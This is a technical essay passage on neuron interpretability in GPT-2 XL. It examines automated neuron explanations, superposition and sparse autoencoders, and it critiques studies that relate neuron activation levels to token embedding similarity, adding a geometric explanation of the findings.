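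Unlike degrees of membership, activations also have no common scale across neurons. They have no upper limit, and their effect depends on the neuron's outgoing weights, so an activation of 0.5 in one neuron can change the residual stream more than an activation of 2 in another. Activations can therefore be used to compare how strongly two tokens belong to one neuron's category, but not how strongly one token belongs to two neurons' categories.

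Treating a neuron's activation as category membership assumes that a single neuron represents its own category, that a higher activation means a better member of that category, and that averaging over contexts loses little of what the neuron responds to. OpenAI collected its data to find out what each neuron responds to, so the data are a good place to start testing these assumptions.

### Descriptions of what a neuron responds to

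Core tokens are the extension of a neuron's supposed category. OpenAI used GPT-4 to automate the search for something closer to an intension, a property that the neuron's strongest inputs share and that a short English phrase could express.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's procedure and reruns it with different prompts. OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly every neuron responded to each token. For each neuron, it gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the strongest responses, with the activations marked, and asked for a description. GPT-4 might answer that the neuron responds to words for moving on foot, such as "walked" and "tiptoed". A second copy of GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts.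 The neuron's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, and said that the vast majority of its descriptions scored poorly. Pichat and colleagues put the average at about 0.15, a correlation at which the predictions account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the activations. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives a similar figure of 0.147 for layer 10. When Lee and colleagues repeated OpenAI's method on randomly chosen neurons, with a different model making the predictions, the average was about 0.12.

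A low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no category. Descriptions written by people also scored low, though higher than GPT-4's, and many of the descriptions GPT-4 wrote were too general. OpenAI suggested that some neurons may represent several concepts, and others a single concept that people have no word for, which Pichat would call "alien-like". But the scores can't support the assumption that a neuron has a category either. Pichat and colleagues justify using average activation partly by OpenAI's hypothesis that a neuron activates for a specific property. OpenAI started from that hypothesis, and its method failed to find the property for most neurons.

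The scores fall with depth, so they are more favourable to layers 0 and 1, the two that the group studied most. Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 best-described neurons were in the early layers. If English phrases can describe neurons anywhere in GPT-2 XL, these two layers are a likely place.

Even high scores can be misleading. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's data. For each description, they collected words and phrases that fitted it, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered it. On average, the neurons responded to 64 per cent of the items that fitted their descriptions, and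 the descriptions covered 50 per cent of the items to which the neurons responded.

Some of the mistakes would be strange in a human category. People disagree about whether bookends are furniture, but not about whether Thursday is a day of the week. Yet a neuron that OpenAI's method had labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. It also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for colour words responded to violet and pink but not to magenta.

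Huang and colleagues explain how such a description can still score well. OpenAI scored each neuron on ten excerpts, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of detecting the mistake is about 0.5 per cent. Presenting "2000" and "2001" equally often would reveal it.

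Their own criterion was also strict, since it counted any activation above zero as a response. A faint activation on an irrelevant word therefore counted against the description. A higher threshold, as in an α-cut, would exclude some of those words, but it wouldn't help with "Thursday", because the neuron didn't respond to that word even at a threshold of zero.

### Whether a higher activation means a better member

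People rate penguins as poorer examples of birds than robins, but a penguin is still a bird. If activation measures membership in the same way, moderately activating tokens should be poorer examples of whatever the most strongly activating tokens have in common. But Pichat and colleagues report an OpenAI result that suggests otherwise, in which GPT-4's descriptions scored lower when it wrote them from material that included tokens with lower activations. GPT-4 may simply have found the longer lists harder to summarise, or the weaker activations may have been responses to something else.

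Work by Muhammad Umair Haider and colleagues, cited by Pichat and colleagues, gives more direct evidence for the second possibility. Haider's team recorded neurons' activations on several collections of texts that people had already sorted by topic or sentiment. In 2025 they reported that when a neuron responds to several concepts, the activations for each concept tend to fall in their own range, with a roughly bell-shaped distribution and little overlap. For such a neuron, a token with an activation of 0.4 may be a clear case of one concept and a token with 0.8 a clear case of another, so it would be a mistake to call the first token half as good a member of the neuron's category.

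This result supports the group's later idea that a neuron divides its activation range into zones, but it fits poorly with the original translation. If the zones carry different concepts, activation works as a label that distinguishes the concepts, and the order of the labels need not mean anything. The group separately tested whether tokens with nearly equal activations also have similar embeddings.

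The activation values also contain a small error. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that it had used a slightly different version of the GELU function from the one GPT-2 was trained with. A copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms gives the size of the resulting errors for GPT-2 Small, a smaller model in the same family. Half are below 0.009, but one in a hundred exceeds 0.08. Errors of this size hardly affect which tokens activate a neuron strongly, but they could change the order of two core tokens whose averages are almost equal. Several of the group's analyses depend on which token comes next in the ranking.

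### What averaging by token hides

OpenAI found a neuron in GPT-2 XL that responds to "had" when the sentence describes how things might have been, as in "Had she left earlier, she would have caught the train", but not in "She had a dog". Pichat and colleagues mention this neuron, along with one that responds to "together" only after "get". Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse and label parts of models, lists a similar neuron in GPT-2 Small. A user has labelled it as responding to "had", "should" and "were" when they mean "if", but nobody has scored the label.

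A hypothetical example shows how averaging activations by token affects such a neuron. Suppose its activation is 3 when "had" or "should" means "if" and 0 when either word means anything else. Suppose also that it always responds weakly to "unless", and that a rare name occurs only once, in a passage that slightly activates the neuron.

| Token | Occurrences | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
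| Rare name | 1 | 0.4 once | 0.40 |
| "unless" | 20 | 0.2 every time | 0.20 |
| "should" | 100 | 3 in 5 cases, 0 in 95 | 0.15 |
| "had" | 100 | 3 in 2 cases, 0 in 98 | 0.06 |

Ranking the tokens by their averages nearly reverses the sensible order. The two words that produce the neuron's strongest responses come last because they usually mean something else, and the name comes first because of a single occurrence. If 100 other tokens had averages above 0.06, "had" would not be a core token. An average of 0.06 could also come from a different kind of neuron, one that responds faintly to "had" every time.

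One could avoid the problem by treating occurrences, and not tokens, as the members of the category:

$$E_n = \{(t, c) : a_n(t, c) \ge \alpha\}$$

With a threshold of 1, this set contains seven occurrences in the example, and the word means "if" in all of them. It is easy to see what the members have in common when their contexts are shown. But the group could not then use its measure of similarity, because GPT-2's embeddings give a token the same vector wherever it occurs. It would have to compare residual stream vectors, which include some of the context.

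Enough neurons depend on context that OpenAI used the failures of averaging to find them. It tried to predict each neuron's activations from a table of its average activation for each token, the same kind of summary as the group's core tokens. If a description of the context predicts a neuron's activations but the table doesn't, the neuron must depend on something outside the token. According to the OpenAI paper's contributor notes, Dan Mossing found many of the paper's more interesting neurons by comparing them with baselines of this kind.

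Context can affect a neuron's activation even in the first layer, not only in deeper layers, where the model has had time to combine words. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) examines attention heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely, with little dependence on what the words are. Together, several of these heads give neurons an approximate summary of the surrounding text, which one first-layer neuron uses to distinguish Commonwealth from American English.

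For such a neuron, the core tokens would probably be misleading in a way that is hard to notice. If the neuron responds to Commonwealth English, words such as "colour" and "lorry" would have high average activations because they occur mostly in Commonwealth texts, and the list would look like a tidy category of British words. But the neuron may also respond to "the" in a British newspaper, and "the" would have a middling average because it is just as common in American texts. The members of the category are passages of text, and the core tokens are only the words most exclusive to those passages.

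Another difficulty is that some neurons' roles are clearer from their effect on the output. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* describes a neuron in GPT-2 Large that is crucial for predicting the word "an". Its weights match the embedding of "an", so its activation makes that word more likely to come next. The words that activate it tend to come before "an" but may have little else in common, so it would be hard to guess the neuron's role from a list of them. Pichat and colleagues call such neurons anticipatory and count them as categories, but the category here is situations in which "an" comes next, and a list of average responses by token records these poorly.

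### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several things that look unrelated, even after accounting for context. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has neurons because features share neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space, which usually involves many neurons.

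Suppose features share the four neurons in a layer, and the layer represents each feature by activating two of them. Four neurons form six different pairs, so the layer can represent six features.

| Feature | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 and 2 |
| Elections | 1 and 3 |
| Tuesdays | 1 and 4 |
| French | 2 and 3 |
| Rain | 2 and 4 |
| Chess | 3 and 4 |

Neuron 1 responds to dogs, elections and Tuesdays, which are unrelated, but the next layer can distinguish them by which other neuron is active. The code becomes ambiguous when too many features occur together. For example, a text about dogs and chess activates all four neurons, and so does one about elections and rain. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at a time.

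The vector for dogs is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and the vector for elections is $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, so their cosine is 0.5. Features interfere less with one another when their cosines are closer to zero. In a larger layer of 6,400 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so the layer can hold many more than 6,400 features with little interference between any two.

If this is right, a list of neuron 1's core tokens would contain words for dogs, elections and Tuesdays, and it would be a mistake to look for a meaning they share. The neuron would be like the letter "k", which helps to spell many unrelated words but has no meaning of its own.

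Pichat and colleagues accept that the responses are mixed but dispute the explanation. They propose that a neuron combines several sub-categories from neurons in the previous layer, and that its most useful responses come from where those sub-categories intersect. On this view, the tokens that activate the neuron most strongly should form a more uniform group than the rest, and the neuron keeps a category of its own. The disagreement is about whether the mixture has a centre. In the superposition example it has none, because dogs and elections activate neuron 1 equally. Pichat and colleagues allow that a layer, or connections between layers, can carry a category jointly, but they study neurons one by one in their experiments.

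Researchers who accept superposition try to recover the features from the neurons' joint activity. The method that became most popular is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the recorded activations of a layer. It converts the layer's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer vector $\mathbf{f}$, then tries to rebuild the original from it:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

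The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises large entries in $\mathbf{f}$, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. For the four neurons above, a successful autoencoder would produce an $\mathbf{f}$ with six entries, one for dogs, one for elections and so on, and only one would be active for most inputs.

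In 2023 researchers at Anthropic published an influential paper in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on activations from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion data points. The autoencoder they studied most closely had 4,096 features. They argued that most of these features were interpretable, and that several had specific effects on the model's output without corresponding to any one neuron.

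OpenAI's study directly compares neurons with directions. For layer 10, the researchers started with random directions, then alternated between adjusting each one to improve its score and getting a new description of it from GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because both scores come from the same layer and scoring method, they are good evidence that some directions are much easier to describe than neurons. They are weaker evidence that the model uses those directions, because the researchers chose them for being easy to describe.

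All this suggests that the group may have chosen the wrong unit, but it doesn't rule out a psychology of categories inside a network. One could treat a feature's activation, instead of a neuron's, as the degree of membership and ask the group's questions again. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* gives another reason to doubt that neurons are the right unit. It compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting values and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that responded to the same inputs. Pichat holds that networks construct their categories, so he can accept that two networks divide the world differently. But if most single-neuron categories change with the starting values, they reveal little about what a network has to represent to predict text.

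### Neurons and features since 2025

By 2023 or 2024, many interpretability researchers thought this argument had been settled in favour of features. Later results have reopened it, partly because sparse autoencoders turned out to have problems too. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting values. In one large case, only about 30 per cent of the features appeared in both autoencoders. That is more agreement than between the neurons of different GPT-2 models, though the two comparisons use different methods. It is still low for a technique meant to discover which features the model really has.

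The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a single weighted sum trained directly on the model's activations, did better on unfamiliar kinds of request than the autoencoders did. The team then made autoencoders a lower research priority. The result concerns only one practical task, and a feature could accurately describe what a model represents but still be a poor detector of harm.

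Neurons have also proved more useful than the superposition hypothesis led people to expect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, the parts of a model that together produce a particular behaviour. They found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether the model made a verb agree with its subject, and that describing the circuit took no more neurons than autoencoder features. This removes one argument for features, that circuits made of neurons are too large to study. It doesn't show that each of the hundred neurons responds to a single category, since a neuron that responds to both dogs and elections can also matter for grammar.

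The discovery of a first-layer neuron for Commonwealth English also supports studying individual neurons, because it shows that a single neuron can have a role that people can state in a phrase. Haider's finding about separate ranges of activation supports this too. If one range of a neuron's activation corresponds to one concept, researchers can study that concept within a single neuron, although they can no longer treat the neuron's activation as a single degree of membership.

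### Neurons that route

Some neurons may be easy to interpret without being much like categories. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied the 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small on 512,000 tokens of encyclopaedia text. He gave names and roles to 27 of them but could not interpret the other 3,000 or so individually. In his account, the 27 carry out routing. They reflect whether the model's prediction needs correcting, and they adjust it in general ways that have little to do with the subject of the text.

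Seven of them, which Balogh calls consensus neurons, are active when the text is proceeding normally. One responds to the continuation of a clause, and another to lists and parallel phrases. He counted how many were active at each token and measured how the whole layer changed the probability of the correct next token. The layer raised that probability by 0.187 on average when none were active and by 0.014 when four were, but lowered it by 0.020 when all seven were. The layer helps most when the text is hard to predict, and slightly worsens predictions that were already good.

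Another neuron is strongly active on 11 per cent of tokens, often on fragments of words, where the model's prediction of the next token is very uncertain. Four other neurons are almost always active with it, and together the five make common words such as "the" and "and" more likely. Ten more mostly suppress wrong candidates, and another five respond to boundaries such as the end of a paragraph.

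Describing these neurons as categories misses most of what is interesting about them. Each consensus neuron is active on between 79 and 91 per cent of all tokens, so its category would include most tokens, and the 100 with the highest averages would be an arbitrary sample of its members. The neuron that signals uncertainty defines a clearer category, but its members are moments when the model lacks a good prediction. The same token can be a member in one sentence and not in the next, depending on how much the model can predict from the earlier words.

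Balogh's account is also limited because it comes from a single-author preprint about one small model and one kind of text. He describes the routing program as a summary of which neurons are active together. He does not claim that the uncertainty neuron controls the others, since switching it off barely changes the model's predictions. He looked for the same structure in the model's other eleven layers and didn't find it, so the neurons Pichat's group studied, in the first two layers of a larger model, may well work differently.

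## Whether tokens that activate a neuron equally are alike

In October 2024 Pichat and colleagues tested whether membership in a neuron's category is related to similarity. They reasoned that if it is, tokens that belong to the category to the same degree should resemble each other, so they expected tokens with nearly equal activations to have embeddings with high cosine similarity.

Items that belong to a human category to the same degree aren't necessarily alike. An olive and a coconut are both poor examples of fruit, but they aren't much like each other, because there are many ways to be a poor example of most categories. So if tokens that activate a neuron equally are unalike, that doesn't distinguish neurons from human categories.

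### Neighbours in the activation ranking

For every neuron in layers 0 and 1, Pichat and colleagues ranked the 100 core tokens by average activation and compared each token with the next, giving 99 pairs per neuron, or about 1.27 million in all. They left out tokens that activate a neuron weakly because they saw no reason for tokens outside a category to be alike. They checked their cosines against three other embedding models, from Alibaba, Mixedbread and WhereIsAI. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL's embeddings, averaged over the 6,400 neurons in each layer.

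| Cosine between neighbours | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Standard deviation | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Lowest pair | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| First quartile | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Third quartile | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Highest pair | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Mean for pairs with equal activation | 0.375 | 0.406 |

Pichat and colleagues count two activations as equal if they agree to two decimal places. Neurons averaged 47 such pairs in layer 0 and 35 in layer 1, because many core tokens have activations just above the cut-off for the top 100. These pairs were no more alike than other neighbours. Their mean cosine was slightly lower, probably because equal activations are most common near the bottom of the ranking, where the group later found that cosines are lowest.

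Neuron 113 in layer 1 is one of the group's examples. It has 19 pairs with equal activation, including these:

| Activation | Neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|
| 1.50 | "pubs", "gluten" |
| 1.66 | "alcohol", "sweets" |
| 1.68 | "alcoholism", "nicotine" |
| 1.81 | "Vanilla", "sweetness" |
| 2.00 | "tobacco", "Croatia" |
| 2.15 | "whiskey", "Tobacco" |
| 2.25 | "Denmark", "vanilla" |
| 2.62 | "Finland", "Sard" |

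Most of the neuron's tokens belong to one of three groups: alcohol and tobacco, sweet foods, and European places. Activation doesn't separate the groups. "Hungary" has an activation of 1.70 and "Finland" 2.62, and both whiskey and vanilla fall between them. In four or five of the 19 pairs, both tokens belong to the same group, which is roughly what shuffling the list would produce.

The group concludes that, overall, how close two tokens are in activation is independent of how close they are in meaning. It uses "categorical discontinuity" to mean that some tokens with neighbouring activations are very unlike, such as "Library" and "kinderg" (the beginning of "kindergarten"), and "categorical inhomogeneity" to mean that the tokens with the same activation aren't the ones most alike.

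### The statistical tests

The group supports both claims with tests that are significant for nearly every neuron or for the layer as a whole. Simple calculations from the published figures show that several of these tests were almost certain to come out as they did. The paper does not include these calculations.

To show discontinuity, Pichat and colleagues called a cosine low if it fell in the bottom tenth of the range between the neuron's lowest and highest cosines. About 5 per cent of pairs did, against the 1 per cent they expected, since they argued that low cosines should be almost absent if similarity followed activation. But a neuron's least similar pair always counts as low under this definition, and with 99 pairs per neuron, that pair alone makes up about 1 per cent, so no neuron could score lower. A normal distribution with layer 0's mean and standard deviation would have about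 7 per cent of its values below the cut-off, so 5 per cent is, if anything, small.

Pichat and colleagues also looked for outliers, pairs of neighbouring tokens so unlike that they fall outside the neuron's usual spread. They found about 0.15 per neuron, which they acknowledge is marginal. The usual rule for outliers would flag about 0.35 in 99 values drawn from a bell curve, so sharp breaks were rarer than in ordinary random variation.

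To test for inhomogeneity, they checked whether the mean cosine of a neuron's equal-activation pairs was below the third quartile for all its neighbours. With GPT-2 XL's embeddings, this held for every neuron. The result is nearly automatic, because the mean of a random sample is usually below the third quartile. For a typical layer 0 neuron, the mean of 47 randomly chosen pairs would be about 0.38, with a standard error of about 0.02, while the third quartile is 0.48. A neuron could fail the test only if its equal-activation pairs were exceptionally alike. The test can therefore rule out a very strong link between activation and similarity, but it can't distinguish a weak link from none.

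Another test gave contradictory results in different embeddings. The researchers took the gap between a neuron's highest cosine and the cosine of its equal-activation pairs, and counted the neurons for which this gap was larger than the first quartile. In layer 0, 80.7 per cent of neurons met this criterion with GPT-2 XL's embeddings but only 3.1 per cent with Alibaba's. The results differ because the test compares a difference between cosines with a cosine. Alibaba's cosines are all fairly high, so its average gap of 0.31 is below its first quartile of 0.52, whereas GPT-2 XL's gap of 0.44 exceeds its first quartile of 0.27. Adding the same amount to every cosine would raise the quartile but leave the gap unchanged, so the result depends mostly on how high a model's cosines are in general. As a share of each neuron's range, the gap is larger in Alibaba's embeddings, at 0.66 against 0.58.

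The highest cosine is also a demanding standard. In the group's examples, it is often between two forms of one word, such as "Casino" and "casino" (0.86) or "listened" and "listen" (0.95), so almost any pair of different words will look dissimilar by comparison.

The larger problem is that the study has no comparison group. Pichat and colleagues did not measure the similarity of core tokens far apart in the ranking or of tokens chosen at random, so the study cannot establish whether tokens with close activations are more alike than others. A cosine of 0.38 may be low on a scale from 0 to 1, but it would indicate considerable likeness if random tokens averaged 0.10, and no more likeness than chance if they averaged 0.38.

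### Similarity rises towards the top of the ranking

In their second study, published a month later, Pichat and colleagues used the same neurons and pairs to test whether likeness depends on how high the activations are. This test needs no outside baseline because it compares pairs within one ranking. They averaged the cosines across neurons at each position from the lowest activation to the highest. The average rose very slowly over the first 40 positions, faster over the next 40 and steeply over the last 20, reaching 0.48 in layer 0 and 0.55 in layer 1. They call this rise categorical convergence.

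They then compared the 21 pairs with the lowest activations in each neuron with the 21 pairs with the highest.

| Embeddings | Layer 0, lowest | Layer 0, highest | Layer 1, lowest | Layer 1, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.364 | 0.417 | 0.393 | 0.459 |
| Alibaba | 0.561 | 0.596 | 0.576 | 0.619 |
| Mixedbread | 0.531 | 0.562 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| WhereIsAI | 0.516 | 0.548 | 0.530 | 0.574 |

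The most strongly activating pairs were more alike in all four sets of embeddings, which makes this the best supported result of the two studies. With GPT-2 XL's embeddings, they were more alike in 76 per cent of layer 0 neurons and 82 per cent of layer 1 neurons. Very dissimilar pairs (low outliers) also became rarer as activation increased. In layer 0, 34 per cent of them were in the quarter of each ranking with the lowest activations and 14 per cent in the quarter with the highest.

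The effect is small in most neurons. It was statistically significant in 30 per cent of neurons in layer 0 and 37 per cent in layer 1, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected by chance. The average effect size (Cliff's delta) in layer 0 was 0.17, which means that a random pair from the top of a ranking is more alike than a random pair from the bottom about 58 per cent of the time. The rank correlation between activation and cosine averaged 0.10 in layer 0 and 0.13 in layer 1, so activation accounts for only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in how alike neighbours are.

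The tests probably overstate the significance of the results somewhat. They assume that pairs are independent, but tokens 1 and 2 form one pair and tokens 2 and 3 form another, so an unusual token 2 affects both cosines. Neurons also share many of their core tokens. This makes the exact percentages unreliable, though the direction of the effect is too consistent to be due to chance.

### Whether ranges of activation separate meanings

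Even if tokens with similar activations aren't especially alike, a neuron could still give different kinds of tokens different activations, such as moderate ones for countries and high ones for drinks. Pichat and colleagues tested this possibility, which they call intra-neuronal attention, in a March 2025 study. They first tested whether clusters of similar tokens had different average activations. They divided each neuron's 100 core tokens into five clusters, once using the tokens' embeddings and once by asking GPT-4 to sort them. The statistical test required at least six tokens in each of the five clusters, and only about a third of the neurons met this requirement.

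The clusters' average activations differed significantly in 18 to 21 per cent of the layer 0 neurons and 30 to 31 per cent of the layer 1 neurons. The highest and lowest cluster averages differed by 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, which Pichat and colleagues consider large. Dealing the 100 tokens at random into five groups of 20 would produce an average gap of about half a standard deviation, and groups of unequal size would produce a larger one. The observed gap is larger than these random gaps, but chance could account for much of it.

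They also measured how far the clusters overlap. For each cluster, they counted all the tokens with activations between those of its lowest and highest members. On average, this range contained between 4.5 and 5.1 times as many tokens as the cluster. Twenty tokens scattered at random through a ranking of 100 would span about 92 places, or 4.6 times as many places as tokens. By this measure, the clusters overlap about as much as they would if activation had nothing to do with meaning. The measure is crude, though, because a single stray token can stretch a cluster's range.

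Pichat and colleagues then divided each neuron's core tokens into four groups of 25 by activation and averaged the cosine similarity of all pairs within each group.

| Activation group | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25 tokens | 0.349 | 0.375 |
| Next 25 | 0.354 | 0.383 |
| Next 25 | 0.364 | 0.396 |
| Highest 25 tokens | 0.393 | 0.426 |

Tokens become more alike with each step up in activation, and the increase is largest at the last step. This replicates the finding of the second 2024 study with many more pairs per group. They conclude that activation picks out a distinct set of tokens only at very high values, and call even this link "tenuous".

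When they let an algorithm choose the boundaries between the four groups, the averages rose from 0.389 to 0.467 in layer 0 and from 0.444 to 0.501 in layer 1. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table, because all four layer 1 averages are higher than any listed there, even though the 100 tokens are the same. Groups of only a few tokens might explain the discrepancy, because their averages depend on very few cosines.

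The table also provides some of the comparison that was missing in October 2024, because its averages come from pairs of tokens up to 24 places apart. Across the four groups, these pairs average 0.365 in layer 0 and 0.395 in layer 1, while immediate neighbours averaged 0.38 and 0.42. Neighbours are therefore more alike by about 0.02. Their third quartiles are also slightly higher, at 0.48 and 0.51, against about 0.475 and 0.499 for all pairs of core tokens. None of the papers makes this comparison, and the differences are small enough that rounding matters. Still, "independent" seems slightly too strong. Tokens with closer activations do appear to be slightly more alike, perhaps because two spellings of one word often have similar activations.

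The overlap between clusters and the separate activation ranges that Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found for different concepts in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* may both be right, though they seem to conflict. Pichat's group looked only at layers 0 and 1, and Haider and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis of GPT-2 also showed substantial overlap in early layers. Distinct ranges appeared from about layer 5 or 6 and became clearer after that. Haider and colleagues also use "neuron" for a single number in the vector that a layer passes on, not for a unit of the MLP, and their concepts apply to whole texts, not to single tokens.

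### The explanation by sub-categories

Pichat and colleagues explain both 2024 results by their view that a neuron combines sub-categories from the previous layer. Tokens from different sub-categories can therefore activate the neuron equally. In neuron 113, "tobacco" might belong to one sub-category and "Croatia" to another, so the two can have equal activations but little in common.

Pichat and colleagues argue that the tokens with the highest activations are more alike because they belong to several sub-categories and so have to satisfy several conditions at once. They regard these tokens as close to the category's prototype. They also relate the pattern to the dispute over whether similarity can hold a human category together. They say the top tokens fit the view that it can, while tokens lower in the ranking fit the critics' view that similarity is too changeable.

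The explanation is plausible for a neuron that takes its inputs from other neurons. But layer 0 has no neurons before it, and tokens are also more alike at higher activations there. One could instead treat directions in the embedding as the sub-categories, but the group traces sub-categories to earlier neurons.

A high activation doesn't require several sub-categories to coincide, since one very large term in the weighted sum can be enough. The 2024 studies didn't measure whether the top tokens activate several precursor neurons together, although this can be measured.

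The group also draws on Nosofsky's generalized context model, in which attention to a dimension stretches the space along it. The group suggests that a neuron's large weights similarly help distinguish highly activating tokens. But in that model, stretching a dimension moves objects further apart and makes them less similar, whereas the highly activating tokens are more similar. A neuron's weights are also the same for every token, so they can't stretch the space only for the highly activating ones.

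Pichat and colleagues fall back on the idea that the mixture is an "alien" category, one for which people have no concept. This is hard to test, because if similar tokens count as evidence of a human-like category and dissimilar tokens count as evidence of an alien one, no cosine similarity could show that a neuron has no category at all.

### A geometric explanation

A simpler explanation, which needs no sub-categories, follows from the formula for a neuron's activation. The group's papers do not include it.

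Because layer normalisation fixes the mean and standard deviation of the 1,600 numbers at each position, the resulting vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ always has a length of $\sqrt{1600} = 40$. One can absorb the learned gains and shifts into the neuron's weights and bias, giving an adjusted weight vector $\mathbf{w}'$ and an adjusted bias $b'$. The neuron's sum before GELU is then

$$z = \mathbf{w}' \cdot \hat{\mathbf{x}} + b' = 40\,\lVert \mathbf{w}' \rVert\, c + b'$$

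where $c$ is the cosine between the input and the weight vector. Everything else on the right is fixed for a given neuron, and GELU rises steadily for positive $z$. So two inputs that produce the same positive activation have the same $c$. They make the same angle with the weight vector, though they may lie on different sides of it.

To see how alike two such inputs are, scale both of them and the weight vector to length 1, and call them $\mathbf{x}$, $\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{w}$. Each input has a part along $\mathbf{w}$ and a part perpendicular to it:

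$$\mathbf{x} = c\,\mathbf{w} + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{y} = c\,\mathbf{w} + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ also have length 1 and are perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$. Multiplying out gives the cosine between the inputs:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = c^2 + (1-c^2)\,\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

If the tokens are otherwise unrelated, $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is zero on average, and the expected cosine is $c^2$. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) gives the general lower bound on the cosine between two vectors that each have a known cosine to a third. When both known cosines are $c$, the bound is $2c^2 - 1$.

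| Cosine of each input to the weights | Expected cosine between the inputs | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Latitude on a globe works the same way. Two towns near the equator can share a latitude and be on opposite sides of the world, but two research stations near the North Pole must be close to each other.

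Both of the group's findings follow from this. Inputs that activate a neuron equally need not be alike, because at moderate values of $c$ they can differ in almost every respect. But inputs are more alike at higher activations, and the increase is steeper at higher values of $c$ because $c$ is squared. Raising $c$ from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.05 to the expected cosine, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.13.

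If two inputs have cosines $c_1$ and $c_2$ to the weights, the expected cosine between them is the product $c_1 c_2$. This is 0.14 for inputs at 0.7 and 0.2, but only 0.04 for two inputs at 0.2. A strongly activating token should therefore resemble a weakly activating one more than two equally weakly activating tokens resemble each other. Equal activation is a poor predictor of likeness partly because the level of both activations matters more than the gap between them.

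Many of the measured cosines are higher than the values of $c^2$ in the table, which assume that the perpendicular parts of two tokens have an average cosine of zero. Real token vectors are related, so suppose this average is $r$ instead. The expected cosine between the tokens becomes $c^2 + (1-c^2)r$. With $r = 0.36$, raising $c$ from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the expected cosine from 0.37 to 0.42, about the same rise as between the lowest and highest pairs in layer 0. These values were chosen to fit, so the match isn't evidence about GPT-2 XL, but it shows that a modest alignment with the weights would be enough to produce a rise of this size.

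The derivation assumes only that the neuron takes a weighted sum, so it applies even to a neuron with random weights. A good control would be to shuffle each neuron's weights, find the new top 100 tokens and repeat the analysis. If likeness rose as much as before, the weighted sum alone would explain the rise. If it rose more in the trained neurons, the difference would indicate how far training had aligned their weights with groups of similar tokens.

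The geometry applies to the vectors that reach the neuron, but Pichat and colleagues measured cosines between embeddings, which leave out position, context and, for layer 1, the output of layer 0's neurons. The rise in similarity should be weaker in the embeddings the more they differ from the neuron's real inputs, but finding out how much weaker requires measuring both. The group acknowledges that the neurons don't work in the embedding space, and offers this as one reason why activation and similarity diverge.

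Goodman objected that calling two things similar means nothing until one specifies the respects that matter. A neuron's weights specify them, and in those respects two inputs with the same activation are exactly alike, because the neuron passes on the same number for both. The cosine between embeddings instead gives every dimension the same weight for all 12,800 neurons. The group found that a neuron's way of comparing tokens differs from this general one, as one would expect of a unit that does anything specific.

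### What the cosine leaves out

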